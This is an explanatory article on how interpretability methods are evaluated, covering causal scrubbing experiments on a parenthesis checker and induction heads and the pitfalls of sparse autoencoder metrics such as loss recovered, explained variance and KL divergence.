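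The improvement from 88% to 93% came from accounting for strings like `))((`, which have equal counts but start with a closing parenthesis. The count heads often treated these as unbalanced, so swapping them in for balanced strings lowered the loss recovered. Chan and colleagues point out that one could not tell from the original 88% that a check was missing.

The researchers then tried to explain where the heads get their information. They believed that a head in the first layer computes, at each position, the share of opening parentheses from there to the end of the string. When they added this claim to their explanation of the count heads, the score was 88%.

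The depth head was harder to explain. Under the detailed hypothesis, its input at each position could come from a different string, as long as that string gave the same result for the depth test there. But the head signals "unbalanced" if any position looks wrong, and with up to 40 separately drawn inputs, at least one often looked wrong. The score fell to 77%. It rose to 84% when the researchers accounted for the fact that the first-layer head also attends somewhat to earlier symbols.

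The combined hypothesis used up to 51 different inputs at once and recovered 72% of the loss. The extra losses from the two detailed accounts, 0.53 and 0.68, add up to almost exactly the combined loss of 1.22.

### Worse than a constant guess

One can do better than a loss of 1.22 without looking at the string. Always giving "balanced" a probability of 26% produces an average loss of

$$-0.26\ln 0.26 - 0.74\ln 0.74 \approx 0.573.$$

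One of the researchers acknowledged this in a later comment and said that the original write-up should probably have included the comparison. On the scale used in the table, the constant guess would score

$$\frac{4.30-0.573}{4.30-0.0003} \approx 87\%.$$

That is 15 percentage points more than the most detailed explanation of the network.

The choice of baseline causes this odd result. Shuffling the labels pairs the network's very confident answers with the wrong strings, which makes about 38% of them wrong. A loss of 4.30 therefore works out to about 11 nats per wrong answer, as if the network had given the correct answer a probability of one in 70,000. Almost any explanation looks good compared with that baseline. Chan and colleagues knew that it was worse than an uninformed but cautious guess. They chose it because they wanted to explain the guesses the network actually makes, and they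 warned that the percentage is not very meaningful as a fraction.

The researcher who made the comparison argued that the 72% still carried information. The scrubbed network keeps the original's extreme confidence, so every mistake adds a lot to its loss. He expected it to do much better than a constant if its outputs were rescaled to suit its new error rate. Its accuracy gives this some support, since it was right 82% of the time, compared with 74% for always answering "unbalanced". A critic replied that nobody else should be expected to care about worse-than-constant numbers without very extensive justification, including adversarial tests.

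Both points seem partly right. The explanation captured some of what the network does, but the 72% figure is poor evidence of how much.

### Induction heads

The other experiment tested a well-known explanation of how language models continue patterns. Suppose a text mentions the Dursleys, and the tokenizer splits the name into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley". When "urs" appears again, an *induction head* attends to the token that followed it last time and makes "ley" more likely.

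An attention head does this with three vectors. It compares a *query* from the current token with a *key* from each earlier token, and where they match, it copies that earlier token's *value*. In the textbook account, a head in the previous layer has already marked each token with the one before it, so the key at "ley" contains "preceded by urs". The query at the second "urs" comes directly from that token and matches this key. The value at "ley" also comes directly from its own token, so the head copies "ley".

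The induction experiment tested a model with two layers of eight attention heads and no MLPs on web text, at tokens where induction tends to help. The intact model's loss was 0.160, and it rose to 0.213 when the two induction heads received unrelated text. Loss recovered is the percentage of this 0.053 gap that an explanation closes. Because the baseline damages only two heads, the percentages aren't comparable with those for the parenthesis checker.

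| Account of the induction heads' inputs | Query only | Key only | Value only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Adds the average effect of first-layer attention | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Lets queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Leaves four first-layer heads intact | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Replaces three of those heads with a simple rule | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

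The textbook account recovered only 35% of the loss, so these heads use much information that the account leaves out. For example, they match on several tokens in a row, and their inputs reflect what the first-layer heads usually add to each token.

The combined score is close to the product of the separate scores. Scrubbing the query, key and value separately lowers the score by 49, 21 and 10 points, to 51%, 79% and 90%. Multiplying these gives 36%, while adding the drops would leave 20%. The product is within two points of the combined score in every row. A likely reason is that the three parts work in sequence. If a bad query has already sent the head to the wrong token, a bad value does little further damage.

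This pattern isn't guaranteed. If either of two components can do a job alone, scrubbing just one of them can score 100% while scrubbing both scores 0%. In the parenthesis checker, the increases in loss came closer to adding up. Scoring a whole explanation therefore requires making all its swaps together.

### Specific claims and high scores

The researchers preferred the account that scored 86% to the one that scored 91%. To reach 91%, they let four first-layer heads run on the real text without any swaps in the queries and keys, so whatever those heads did counted as explained, even if nobody understood it.

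Three of the four heads mostly attend to copies of the current token. For the 86% account, the researchers replaced each of these heads in the query with an idealized head that attends only to the current token, and took the difference between the real and ideal outputs from another text. In the key, they went back to the simpler account that uses only the last three tokens. This hypothesis allows more swaps, so it is a stronger claim about the network and has more chances to fail.

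A hypothesis that everything matters allows no swaps, so it always scores 100%, just as an exact copy of the activations would. Chan and colleagues prefer more specific explanations, all else equal, but do not define specificity.

A related problem is that the test treats each human-readable step as a single unit. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* (2023) gives the example of a step described as "sorts a list". The test checks that this part of the network sorts, but not which sorting algorithm it uses, and two algorithms that agree on the test data may differ on other inputs. The analysis describes an interpretation as "only as reassuring as the most malicious implementation compatible with it". Dividing the step into smaller ones can reduce the problem, but usually lowers the score.

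### How false hypotheses pass

*Practical Pitfalls* also tested the method on small programs whose workings were known.

Causal scrubbing did well on a program that added four digits in a fixed order. The scrubbed loss was zero for correct hypotheses and rose as the hypothesised order became more wrong. But causal scrubbing failed on a program that added up a list of numbers and then wrongly added 2. The last number in each list was either 1 or −1, and the false hypothesis was that this number made no difference. Swapping it for another list's last number changed nothing half the time, leaving an error of 2. A quarter of the swaps cancelled the program's mistake, and another quarter increased the error to 4. The average error was still 2, so the false hypothesis recovered 100% of the loss.

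This kind of cancellation can only happen in a network that makes mistakes, because otherwise no swap can improve its answers. Effects can also cancel between components. Chan and colleagues describe a case where an induction head adds 10 to the score of the correct token, an inhibiting head subtracts 3, and other parts add 3. An explanation that mentions only the induction head gets the total right but omits the inhibiting head and the other parts.

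The test also can't show which of two features the network uses if they always occur together in the data, because the same swaps preserve both. Even a loose correlation can hide a mistake. The count heads supposedly get their information from a first-layer head, but when the researchers gave them that head's output on a random string instead, the score dropped only from 88% to 84%.

More specific claims can even score higher. In one version of the parenthesis experiment, the researchers split the depth head's input at each position into several pieces and drew each piece from a different string. This allowed more swaps, which should have lowered the score, but it rose from 77% to 84%. The original inputs carried faint signs of imbalance that the hypothesis didn't mention, and mixing the pieces obscured them. The researchers concluded that the improvement was not legitimate.

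Chan and colleagues also constructed a case where a false hypothesis makes a model look far better than it is. The model is asked for the value of a bit that it cannot compute. A correct answer earns 2 points in easy rounds and 10 in hard rounds, while a wrong answer loses 1 point in easy rounds and 20 in hard rounds. Answering "I don't know" always scores 0. The model does best by guessing in easy rounds and declining in hard ones, which earns an average of 0.25 points per round if the two kinds of round are equally common.

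Now suppose someone claims that the model gives the correct answer in hard rounds. The test can then replace a hard round with an easy one in which the model happened to guess the right bit. This happens in half the hard rounds and earns 10 points each time. The average rises to about 2.6 points per round because the false hypothesis allows the test to substitute correct answers.

### An adversary and a finer measure

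Chan and colleagues doubted that any efficient procedure could reject every false explanation. They proposed adding an adversary, a person or program that tries to change the score by forbidding some of the swaps. A large change suggests that the explanation leaves out something important.

In the guessing game, an adversary could forbid swaps between easy and hard rounds, and the average would fall from 2.6 back to 0.25. In the parenthesis checker, requiring all the pieces at a position to come from the same string would lower the score from 84% back to 77%.

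Researchers often rewrite a network in an equivalent form before stating a hypothesis, for example by splitting a component's output into a predicted part and a remainder. Under the proposal, an adversary might want a different rewriting, and Chan and colleagues had no general way to combine the two.

Forbidding swaps also would not expose the mistake in the program that adds 2, because its average error is 2 whether or not the last number stays fixed. A commenter on *Practical Pitfalls* suggested choosing the allowed swaps that make the hypothesis look worst. Always swapping in a 1 would raise the average error to 3 and expose the mistake.

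A simpler remedy, which *Practical Pitfalls* recommends, is to compare losses one example at a time. For the same program, the loss changes by 2 on half the inputs, so the average absolute change is 1 even though the average loss stays the same. Comparing the outputs themselves would also reveal differences that don't affect the loss.

Chan and colleagues preferred average loss because they did not want to explain noise. A network might make random errors unrelated to why it performs well, and an explanation of its performance can reasonably omit them. The objection, raised in the discussion of *Practical Pitfalls*, is that a mechanism with no net effect on one set of inputs may matter a lot on another. The objection is the stronger argument for safety purposes, since the aim is often to predict what a model will do in situations the test data didn't cover.

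### Circuit testing since 2022

Redwood Research stopped doing interpretability research a few months after this work. Buck Shlegeris, one of the researchers, later wrote in a review on the page of *Causal Scrubbing* that its negative results had helped convince the team to stop. He suspected that others had not adopted the method because it was awkward to implement and because it made explanations look bad, which he thought they were. He now favours judging work on model internals by whether it helps with practical tasks. Another researcher replied that causal scrubbing had been useful on small models, and that an explanation of how networks do modular arithmetic had held up well.

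No single test replaced causal scrubbing. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024) found that most interpretability studies still used ad hoc evaluations. Much of the later work tests circuits without specifying what every component computes. ACDC, an automated method partly inspired by causal scrubbing, searches for the connections a task depends on and removes the rest.

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) introduced statistical tests of whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour is confined to the circuit, and whether the circuit contains unnecessary parts. It applied them to six published circuits. In two, removing 20% of the connections hardly changed how well the circuit approximated the model.

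*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) presents a broader framework for tests that swap activations as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability. Such a test can change an intermediate value in both the explanation and the network, then check whether their outputs change in the same way. Causal scrubbing makes only swaps that should have no effect according to the explanation. It can therefore pass an explanation that gives an important role to an idle component, an error that changing the component's value would reveal because the network's output would not respond.

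## A sparse autoencoder on GPT-4: reconstruction error against lost performance

Causal scrubbing gave misleadingly high percentages partly because its baseline was worse than a constant guess. Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained one on GPT-4. It recovered 98.2% of the loss on the usual scale, but with the autoencoder in place, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

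The SAE had 16 million features and was trained on 40 billion tokens. It reconstructed the residual stream five-sixths of the way through GPT-4, using only the K most active features on each token. Large SAEs tend to have many features that never activate. In an earlier Anthropic SAE, only 12 million of the 34 million features were in use. Gao and colleagues reduced the share that never activated to 7%, which left about 15 million working features.

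### Two errors

The *reconstruction error* is one minus the explained variance. The *downstream loss* is the rise in next-token loss that the SAE's reconstructions cause.

Reconstruction error and lost performance often fall together. When Gao and colleagues made their SAEs larger without changing the number of active features, the rise in the model's loss followed a smooth power law in the reconstruction error. But at the same reconstruction error, SAEs that keep only the K largest features raised the loss less than other kinds did. And when the researchers let many more features activate than in training, the reconstructions became much worse, while the loss changed less.

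Larger dictionaries may never remove the reconstruction error completely. The formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to their GPT-4 results has an error floor of about 0.18 with 128 active features, so even an unlimited dictionary would leave about 18% of the variance unexplained. They suggested that some of this might be unstructured noise.

### How 98.2% and 10% can both be true

Setting the whole residual stream to zero partway through a model destroys nearly everything it has computed so far. The resulting loss is so high that almost any replacement looks good next to it. Here is an invented example for a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens:

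| What the later layers receive | Loss in nats | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| The original activations | 2 | 100% |
| The SAE's reconstructions | 3 | 91% |
| Zeros | 13 | 0% |

The SAE recovers 10 of the 11 nats, or 91%. But the typical probability of the correct token drops from about 14% to 5%, which is a large decline in ability. A model that ignored the text and gave all 50,000 tokens the same probability would have a loss of 10.8 and a score of 20%. Any language model with a loss below 3.1 would score over 90%, even if it worked completely differently.

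A baseline that raises the loss less gives the same SAE a lower score. If replacing the activations with their average gave a loss of 7, the SAE would recover 80%. With a baseline loss of 4, it would recover 50%. Comparing two SAEs at the same place in the same model is safer, because changing the baseline doesn't change which one scores higher. Readers can also choose their own baseline if a paper reports the losses themselves.

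Gao and colleagues preferred to measure the lost performance in pretraining compute. A language model would need 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute to reach the same loss as GPT-4 with the SAE inserted. Each further improvement in loss takes more compute than the last, so a small rise in loss can correspond to a large drop in compute, and the 10% figure is not the share of GPT-4 that the SAE explains.

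For illustration, suppose that loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05. In the example above, a loss of 3 would then correspond to about one three-thousandth of the original model's compute. An SAE that recovered 98.2% of the 11-nat gap would raise the loss by 0.2 nats, from 2 to 2.2, which would still correspond to only about 15% of the original compute.

### Calibrating the compute scale

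This measure requires knowing how loss depends on compute for models of the same kind. OpenAI had a series of smaller models with GPT-4's architecture and training setup. Researchers studying a single released model usually don't have such a series, and training one is expensive.

A small error in the curve's exponent also changes the compute estimate a lot. With the exponent of −0.05, a model trained with a tenth of the compute has a loss of about 2.24 instead of 2. If the true exponent were −0.07, the same loss would correspond to 19% of the compute, nearly twice as much.

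The result also depends on where the SAE is inserted. An SAE on one attention layer's output can look better than one on the residual stream because it only has to reproduce that layer's contribution, not everything the earlier layers have added. Loss recovered partly adjusts for this, since its baseline is the loss when the same activations are ablated.

Compute-equivalent loss is still the more informative of the two figures for GPT-4, because it compares the model with an SAE inserted to intact models. But it matches models only on average loss, so GPT-4 with an SAE might make quite different mistakes from a smaller model with the same loss.

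Both figures can be calculated without understanding the features. Gao and colleagues tried a stricter test on GPT-2. A program described each feature by short patterns of tokens, with wildcards for tokens that didn't matter. They then used these descriptions to predict when each feature would activate, and ran the model on the predictions. The descriptions explained more of GPT-2 than simple statistics about pairs of neighbouring tokens, a far more modest result than 98.2%. Many of the features they found in GPT-4 responded to several unrelated things.

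### Why a small distance can do a lot of damage

Squared error weights every direction in activation space equally, regardless of how later layers use it. Suppose that activations have a variance of 99 along one direction and 1 along another, and that the later layers use only the second. An SAE that reproduces the first direction and drops the second explains 99% of the variance but removes the only information the later layers use, while an SAE that does the opposite explains 1% and leaves the model's output unchanged.

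Training on squared error can push SAEs towards the first case. Olmo, Wilson and colleagues argue in *Features that Make a Difference* that this training biases SAEs towards neglecting features that have small activations but strongly influence the output.

Some real models are nearly as lopsided as the example. A few of their activation values are enormous and often change little from one text to another. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* examined ten models and found that a single direction held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in their middle layers. The SAEs reproduced this direction almost perfectly. For Qwen-2.5-7B, they explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance in all the other directions. Those directions held only about 0.11% of the total, so missing a third of their variance reduced the total explained by only about 0.04 percentage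 points.

The paper's remedy is to subtract the dominant direction before training the SAE and add it back to the reconstruction. In the affected models, SAEs trained this way increased the loss by up to 44% less than SAEs trained without the subtraction, with the same number of active features.

### Different formulas for explained variance

Published figures for explained variance don't all use the same formula. Heimersheim, an interpretability researcher at Apollo Research, identified three versions:

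- Use the conventional formula, which divides the average squared error by the variance.
- Do the division separately for each activation, and average the ratios. SAEBench and SAELens, two widely used software packages, did this when he checked.
- Calculate the explained variance separately for each dimension of the vector, and average the results.

The choice of formula can make a large difference. If two activations have squared distances of 100 and 4 from the mean, and squared errors of 5 and 2, the conventional formula gives an explained variance of 1 − 7/104, or 93%. Averaging the two ratios, 0.05 and 0.5, and subtracting the result from 1 gives 72.5%, because the activation closer to the mean counts as much as the one farther away.

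Gao and colleagues scaled every activation to the same length before measuring the error, so unusually large activations had less influence on their results.

Heimersheim noticed the discrepancy while comparing SAEs with a much cruder method. He grouped the activations of a small model, Pythia-70M, into 4,096 or 16,384 clusters and replaced each activation with the centre of its cluster. This explained 72% to 87% of the variance, about as much as basic SAEs, though better SAEs often exceeded 90%. He didn't treat the result as evidence for or against SAEs, but it does show that an explained variance of 80% is weak evidence that a model builds its activations by adding up features.

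### SAE errors and random errors

The next-token loss can miss changes in the probabilities of all the other tokens. The *KL divergence* compares all the probabilities:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i},$$

where $p_i$ is the original model's probability for token $i$ and $q_i$ is the probability after the replacement. Suppose the original model gives the correct token 40% and two others 50% and 10%. If the replacement swaps the last two, the loss on that token stays the same, but the KL divergence is 0.64 nats.

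In 2024, Wes Gurnee used this measure to test whether SAE errors behave like random noise. He replaced GPT-2's activations with SAE reconstructions, and then with random points at the same distance from the originals. The reconstructions raised the KL divergence and the loss about 2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did, depending on the layer. Changing only the length of the activations to match the reconstructions had almost no effect, so the damage came from the direction of the errors. *Feature Integration Spaces* (2025) repeated the KL test and found a ratio of about 3.

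Gurnee called the errors pathological, but suspected that the random points might be a poor comparison. Lee and Heimersheim (2024) tested this in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*. Activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and a completely random error falls mostly in directions where real activations hardly vary. They instead set the direction of the error using the difference between two random vectors with the same pattern of variation as real activations, or between two real activations. Both kinds of error did about as much damage as the SAE errors in the middle layer they studied most closely, though the match varied considerably between layers.

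This rebuttal is convincing on its main point, that SAE errors don't seem unusually harmful for their size. But it also means the errors disturb GPT-2 about as much as realistic changes to its activations do, so one can't dismiss them as harmless noise.

In *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, Karvonen (2025) removed 20% to 50% of the rise in loss by training SAEs on squared error as usual, then adding the KL divergence to the training objective for only the last 25 million tokens. Small adjustments to the language model or to the SAE's output also helped, but combining them with the extra training added little. Karvonen concluded that the adjustments and the extra training were probably correcting the same simple error.

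*Feature Integration Spaces* supports a similar conclusion. Adding a second module to the SAE lowered the ratio in Gurnee's test from 2.99 to 2.1. The module had a part for interactions between features, but nearly all the improvement came from its linear part. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* could also predict about half of the error vector linearly from the original activation.

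### Training on the lost performance

One can train an SAE to directly minimize its effect on the model's predictions. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) did this with GPT-2 in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*. They ran the model's frozen later layers on the SAE's output and trained the SAE to reduce the KL divergence from the original model's predictions, with a penalty to keep the number of active features low. With the same number of active features, the increase in loss from these *end-to-end* SAEs was less than 45% of the increase from ordinary ones.

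The drawback is that a reconstruction can lead to the right output through different computations from the original model's. For example, it might trigger a transformation in a later layer that the original model uses for something else. Braun and colleagues found signs of this problem when the end-to-end SAE gave similar predictions to an ordinary SAE, but with later-layer activations much further from the originals.

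They therefore trained a third kind of SAE, which also had to keep the later activations close to their original values. The table compares three SAEs that do similar damage to GPT-2, whose intact loss was 3.139:

| Training objective | Active features per token | Features in use | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruct the activation | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Match the output | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
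| Match the output and later activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

In the last layers, the third SAE's errors were about as small as the ordinary SAE's, although it used only about half as many features per token. This is good evidence that the ordinary SAE uses many features for details that hardly affect the output. It doesn't fully rule out a different route, because the errors in later layers are small but not zero.

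End-to-end training took 2 to 3.5 times as long. Karvonen's brief extra step matched or beat end-to-end training in most of his comparisons, but did worse when only 20 features could be active. Lee and Heimersheim found that changing an activation along an end-to-end feature affected GPT-2's output no more than changing it along an ordinary SAE feature. They had expected a larger effect because end-to-end features are selected for their effect on the output.

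Braun and colleagues considered the objection that a measure becomes less useful once people optimize for it. They replied that explanations should account for as much of the network's performance as possible, so it makes sense to train for that. This is reasonable if performance means matching the original network's behaviour, but less so if it means predicting text well.

*ScopeSAE* (2026) shows how far reconstruction error and lost performance can diverge. With 64 active features, inserting its SAE made the language model better at predicting the next token than the original model, which is more than 100% of the loss recovered on the usual scale. But its reconstruction error was 0.24, compared with 0.13 for a standard SAE, and its KL divergence was about 4.5 times as high. The paper argues that the SAE removes parts of the activation that don't help prediction, and it attributes the higher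 figures to sharper predictions rather than poor reconstruction. Even so, a change that improves the predictions is still an error when the goal is to explain the original model.

### Good reconstructions without the true features

The true features of a language model are unknown, so researchers have tested SAEs on artificial activations built from known features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation by summing about 20 of them. They gave the SAEs the correct total number of features and the correct number to use for each activation.

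In the more realistic version, some features were much more common than others. Four kinds of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them found only 7% to 9% of the true features, almost all among the most common. The fourth, TopK, found 43%. When all the features were equally common, TopK found 99.9% of them. Another kind explained 67% of the variance but came close to only 3 of the 3,200 features.

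These results show that explained variance can't be read as the share of features found, though it may still help to rank SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues also tested the same four kinds of SAE on Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a larger artificial benchmark whose features are correlated and form hierarchies. With 20 active features, ranking the SAEs by explained variance gave the same order as ranking them by how close their features were to the true ones.

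In the next test, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on real activations from Google's Gemma-2-2B while holding some of the SAEs' parts at or near random values. If the usual scores measured whether an SAE had learned the model's features, these SAEs should have scored much worse than fully trained ones.

| SAE | Explained variance | Concept detection | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
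| Feature directions kept near random values | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Feature directions fixed at random values | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Encoder fixed at random values | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Concept detection measures how accurately the single best feature identifies a property such as the language of a text, where guessing scores 0.5. Causal editing tests whether changing features can alter one fact, such as which country Paris is in, without altering others. An automated test of whether people could describe the features gave scores of 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the SAE kept near random values.

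The handicapped SAEs explained significantly less variance than the trained ones in all 30 of Korznikov and colleagues' comparisons, so their claim that the two match is too strong for reconstruction. Fixing the directions completely nearly tripled the unexplained share of variance, from 0.148 to 0.430. The SAE whose directions were kept "near" random values could still learn to some extent, because each direction could move up to 37 degrees from where it started. That is enough to reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a feature at right angles to the starting direction.

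The objection is stronger for the other scores. In about a third of the comparisons, the fully trained SAE wasn't significantly better at concept detection or causal editing. With over 70,000 features, even a random dictionary is likely to contain one that roughly tracks a given concept.

Good scores don't guarantee that two training runs will learn the same features, either. In one setup in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), cutting the training data by a factor of 100 lowered loss recovered only from 0.958 to 0.948. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* found that, with limited training, reconstruction error can appear stable while dictionaries from different runs are hardly more alike than random ones.

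### Measures in use in 2025 and 2026

Zero ablation is still common despite Gao and colleagues' objection. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), now the standard collection of SAE tests, uses it to define loss recovered. *Aligned Training* and *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* used the same baseline in 2026.

SAEBench treats good reconstruction with few active features as necessary but not sufficient, and also tests how well the features separate and represent concepts. These tests can reverse a ranking based on reconstruction. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn general features and more specific ones in nested groups, reconstructed activations slightly worse than other kinds of SAE but separated concepts much better.

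The added tests also have problems. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) found that scores on two of them could fall as an SAE trained for longer. Chanin also compared four very similar kinds of SAE, training each three times. Only 7 of 34 measures reliably distinguished the kinds, and four of those seven measured reconstruction.

Reconstruction scores are much less noisy than most of the alternatives, which gives researchers a practical reason to keep reporting them. But a better score can be misleading. In SynthSAEBench, Matching Pursuit SAEs improved their reconstructions by exploiting interference between overlapping features, without learning the true features.

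## What the sparse autoencoder's error contains

SAE errors are disruptive, and they can also be large. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* measured them for Gemma Scope, a public set of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. On the paper's task prompts, SAEs with about 100 active features left 6% of the variance unexplained at the lowest layer and 53% at layer 22.

As Gao and colleagues suggested, some of the error might be unstructured noise, which nobody could explain further. The error might also contain features that the SAE failed to learn. Researchers often call what the SAE leaves unexplained "dark matter", although *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) warns that they use this name for several different quantities.

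### Predicting the error from the activation

In *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Joshua Engels, Logan Smith and Max Tegmark tried to tell noise from structure in the error by predicting it from the original activation. A complicated enough formula would always succeed, because it could run the SAE and subtract its output from the activation. They therefore allowed only linear predictions, which are weighted sums of the activation's entries plus a constant. For each test, they collected about 247,000 activations from models in the Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 families, fitted the weights on 150,000 and tested the predictions on the rest.

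A linear formula captured 70% to 95% of the variation in the error's squared length from one token to the next, depending on the model, the layer and the SAE. Predicting the whole error vector, including its direction, was harder. A linear formula captured between 15% and 72% of its variance, typically about half.

We would expect the error's length to be predictable if the error consisted of features that the SAE hasn't learned. Suppose one such feature is either off or on with a strength of 3. When it is on, it adds 9 to the squared length of the error. Multiplying the activation's component in that feature's direction by 3 also gives 9 when the feature is on and 0 when it is off. The same method works for a sum of many features, as long as their directions are nearly at right angles. Noise unrelated to the activation would have an unpredictable length.

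Shrinkage explains only part of why a linear function of the activation can predict the error vector. Gemma Scope reconstructions are about 10% shorter than the original activations, so a linear function could predict the error well by supplying the missing length along the activation's direction. If it did only that, its prediction would have a cosine similarity of nearly 1 with the activation, but Engels and colleagues found a similarity of about 0.5.

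They also compared SAEs of different sizes on the same text. Small and large SAEs mostly reconstructed the same tokens badly. Multiplying a small SAE's squared error on each token by a constant gave a good estimate of a large SAE's error on that token.

### Absent features, linear error and nonlinear error

Engels and colleagues used the linear predictions to divide the unexplained variance into three parts. *Absent features* are the part that disappears as the dictionary gets wider. *Linear error* can also be predicted linearly from the activation, but it remains however wide the dictionary gets. *Nonlinear error* is the part that can't be predicted linearly.

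The following invented figures, in per cent of the total variance, show how the parts change with width:

| Dictionary | Absent features | Linear error | Nonlinear error | Total unexplained | Share of the error that is linearly predictable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 10 | 5 | 15 | 30 | 50% |
| Wide | 5 | 5 | 15 | 25 | 40% |
| Unlimited | 0 | 5 | 15 | 20 | 25% |

This is the pattern in the middle layers of the two Gemma models when the number of active features is held fixed. Wider SAEs had smaller errors, but the nonlinear part of the error stayed about the same size, so a linear formula predicted a smaller share of the error. The bottom row is an extrapolation, since nobody can train an SAE of unlimited width. In other layers, the nonlinear part seemed to shrink somewhat with width, though there were fewer SAEs to compare.

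They propose that an activation is a sum of sparse features plus a dense component, which is spread over too many directions for a few features to represent. Linear error would then come mostly from the dense component, and nonlinear error mostly from the SAE's mistakes, such as inaccurate estimates of how strongly a feature is active.

They checked this on artificial activations made from SAE reconstructions, whose features they knew. They removed some features from the dictionary and added noise either to the activation, to imitate a dense component, or to the reconstruction, to imitate the SAE's mistakes. Their method's estimates correlated closely with the two kinds of noise, at 0.98 and 0.90. But the method failed on activations that were sums of random directions, so the explanation depends on real activations being more like SAE reconstructions than like these sums.

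The length of the nonlinear part was harder to predict than that of the rest of the error, which suggests that the nonlinear part contains fewer unlearned features. New SAEs trained on each part left 59% of the nonlinear part and 54% of the linearly predictable part unexplained, and the features from the nonlinear part scored about 5 percentage points lower on an automated interpretability test. These differences are small, and the SAE trained on the nonlinear part still found a good deal of sparse structure, explaining 41% of that part.

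### Attempts to shrink the nonlinear part

If the nonlinear part of the error comes from the SAE's mistakes, choosing the active features more carefully ought to reduce it. Engels and colleagues kept the dictionary and replaced the encoder with a slower search that picks the best features for each activation. The total unexplained variance fell by 3% to 5%, but the nonlinear part hardly changed. This suggests that the encoder is not the main source of the nonlinear part, though errors in the learned feature directions could still be.

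The reconstructions from SAEs on the preceding attention layer, MLP and residual stream helped more, predicting between 4% and 14% of the nonlinear error and 6% to 10% of the whole error. Using these predictions could make the error nodes in circuit diagrams a little smaller. The SAE's own reconstruction predicted 50% of the nonlinear error, but this figure is misleading because the nonlinear error is partly calculated from the reconstruction.

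*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) trained SAEs for Gemma-2-9B only on clinical text and compared them with the general-purpose Gemma Scope SAEs. The clinical SAEs left a smaller error, and a larger share of it was nonlinear. Much of the general SAEs' error on this text was therefore linear structure that a dictionary with its capacity devoted to medicine could have represented.

Making an SAE wider may not be enough to provide that capacity. Some features lie on a curve, such as a circle, and an SAE can reduce its error slightly by covering the curve with many narrow features. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) argues that wider SAEs may do this at the expense of learning rarer features. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) shows in theory that even an optimal dictionary can stably leave a feature in the error under some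 conditions. The study also tested SAEs trained on web text on computer code, and the clearest signs of missing structure involved whitespace, which matters much more in code than in prose.

### A small share of the variance can be perfectly readable

Suppose a model's activations have a total variance of 1,000. Along one direction, they take the value +1 when the user wants help with a crime and −1 otherwise, and nothing else affects that direction. This flag has a variance of 1, or 0.1% of the total, if both kinds of request are equally common, and less if criminal requests are rare. Anyone who knows the direction can still read the flag without error.

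An SAE that drops the flag loses only 0.1 percentage points of explained variance. Training on squared error encourages dropping the flag, because representing it uses one of the few active features and reduces the error by only 1 unit. An SAE that explains 85% of the variance leaves 150 units unexplained, enough for 150 such flags.

Deshpande (2026), in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, works out the difference between the two ways of counting. Take a direction with variance $s$, and a linear readout with a penalty $\lambda$ that keeps its weights small. Omitting the direction costs

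$$s \ \text{ in squared error, but } \ \left(\frac{s}{s+\lambda}\right)^2 \text{ in lost readability.}$$

Omitting the flag adds 1 to the squared error, and omitting a direction with a variance of 100 adds 100. With $\lambda = 0.1$, readability falls by 0.83 and 0.998 respectively. The flag matters nearly as much as the larger direction by this measure because, beyond a certain point, extra variance makes a direction hardly any easier to read.

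Two reconstructions can have the same squared error and the same number of active features but preserve different information. Deshpande proves this with a two-dimensional example in which one reconstruction distorts only the readout of the first variable and the other distorts only the readout of the second.

The paper also proposes an SAE that preserves more readouts. Its training penalizes disagreement between the predictions of linear readouts fitted to the original activations and those of readouts fitted to the reconstructions. In three pairs of training runs on GPT-2, this reduced the disagreement on new text by 10.6% to 11.4%, with almost exactly the same reconstruction error as an ordinary SAE. Of a large set of random prediction targets, the new SAE preserved 67% to 69% noticeably better than the ordinary one and 9% to 10% noticeably worse.

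The gain didn't carry over to every task. Inserting the new reconstructions kept GPT-2's output on ordinary text slightly closer to the original than the ordinary SAE did. But GPT-2 did 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points worse at completing sentences like "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". In a test on another small model, probes using only a few features recognized concepts no better than before.

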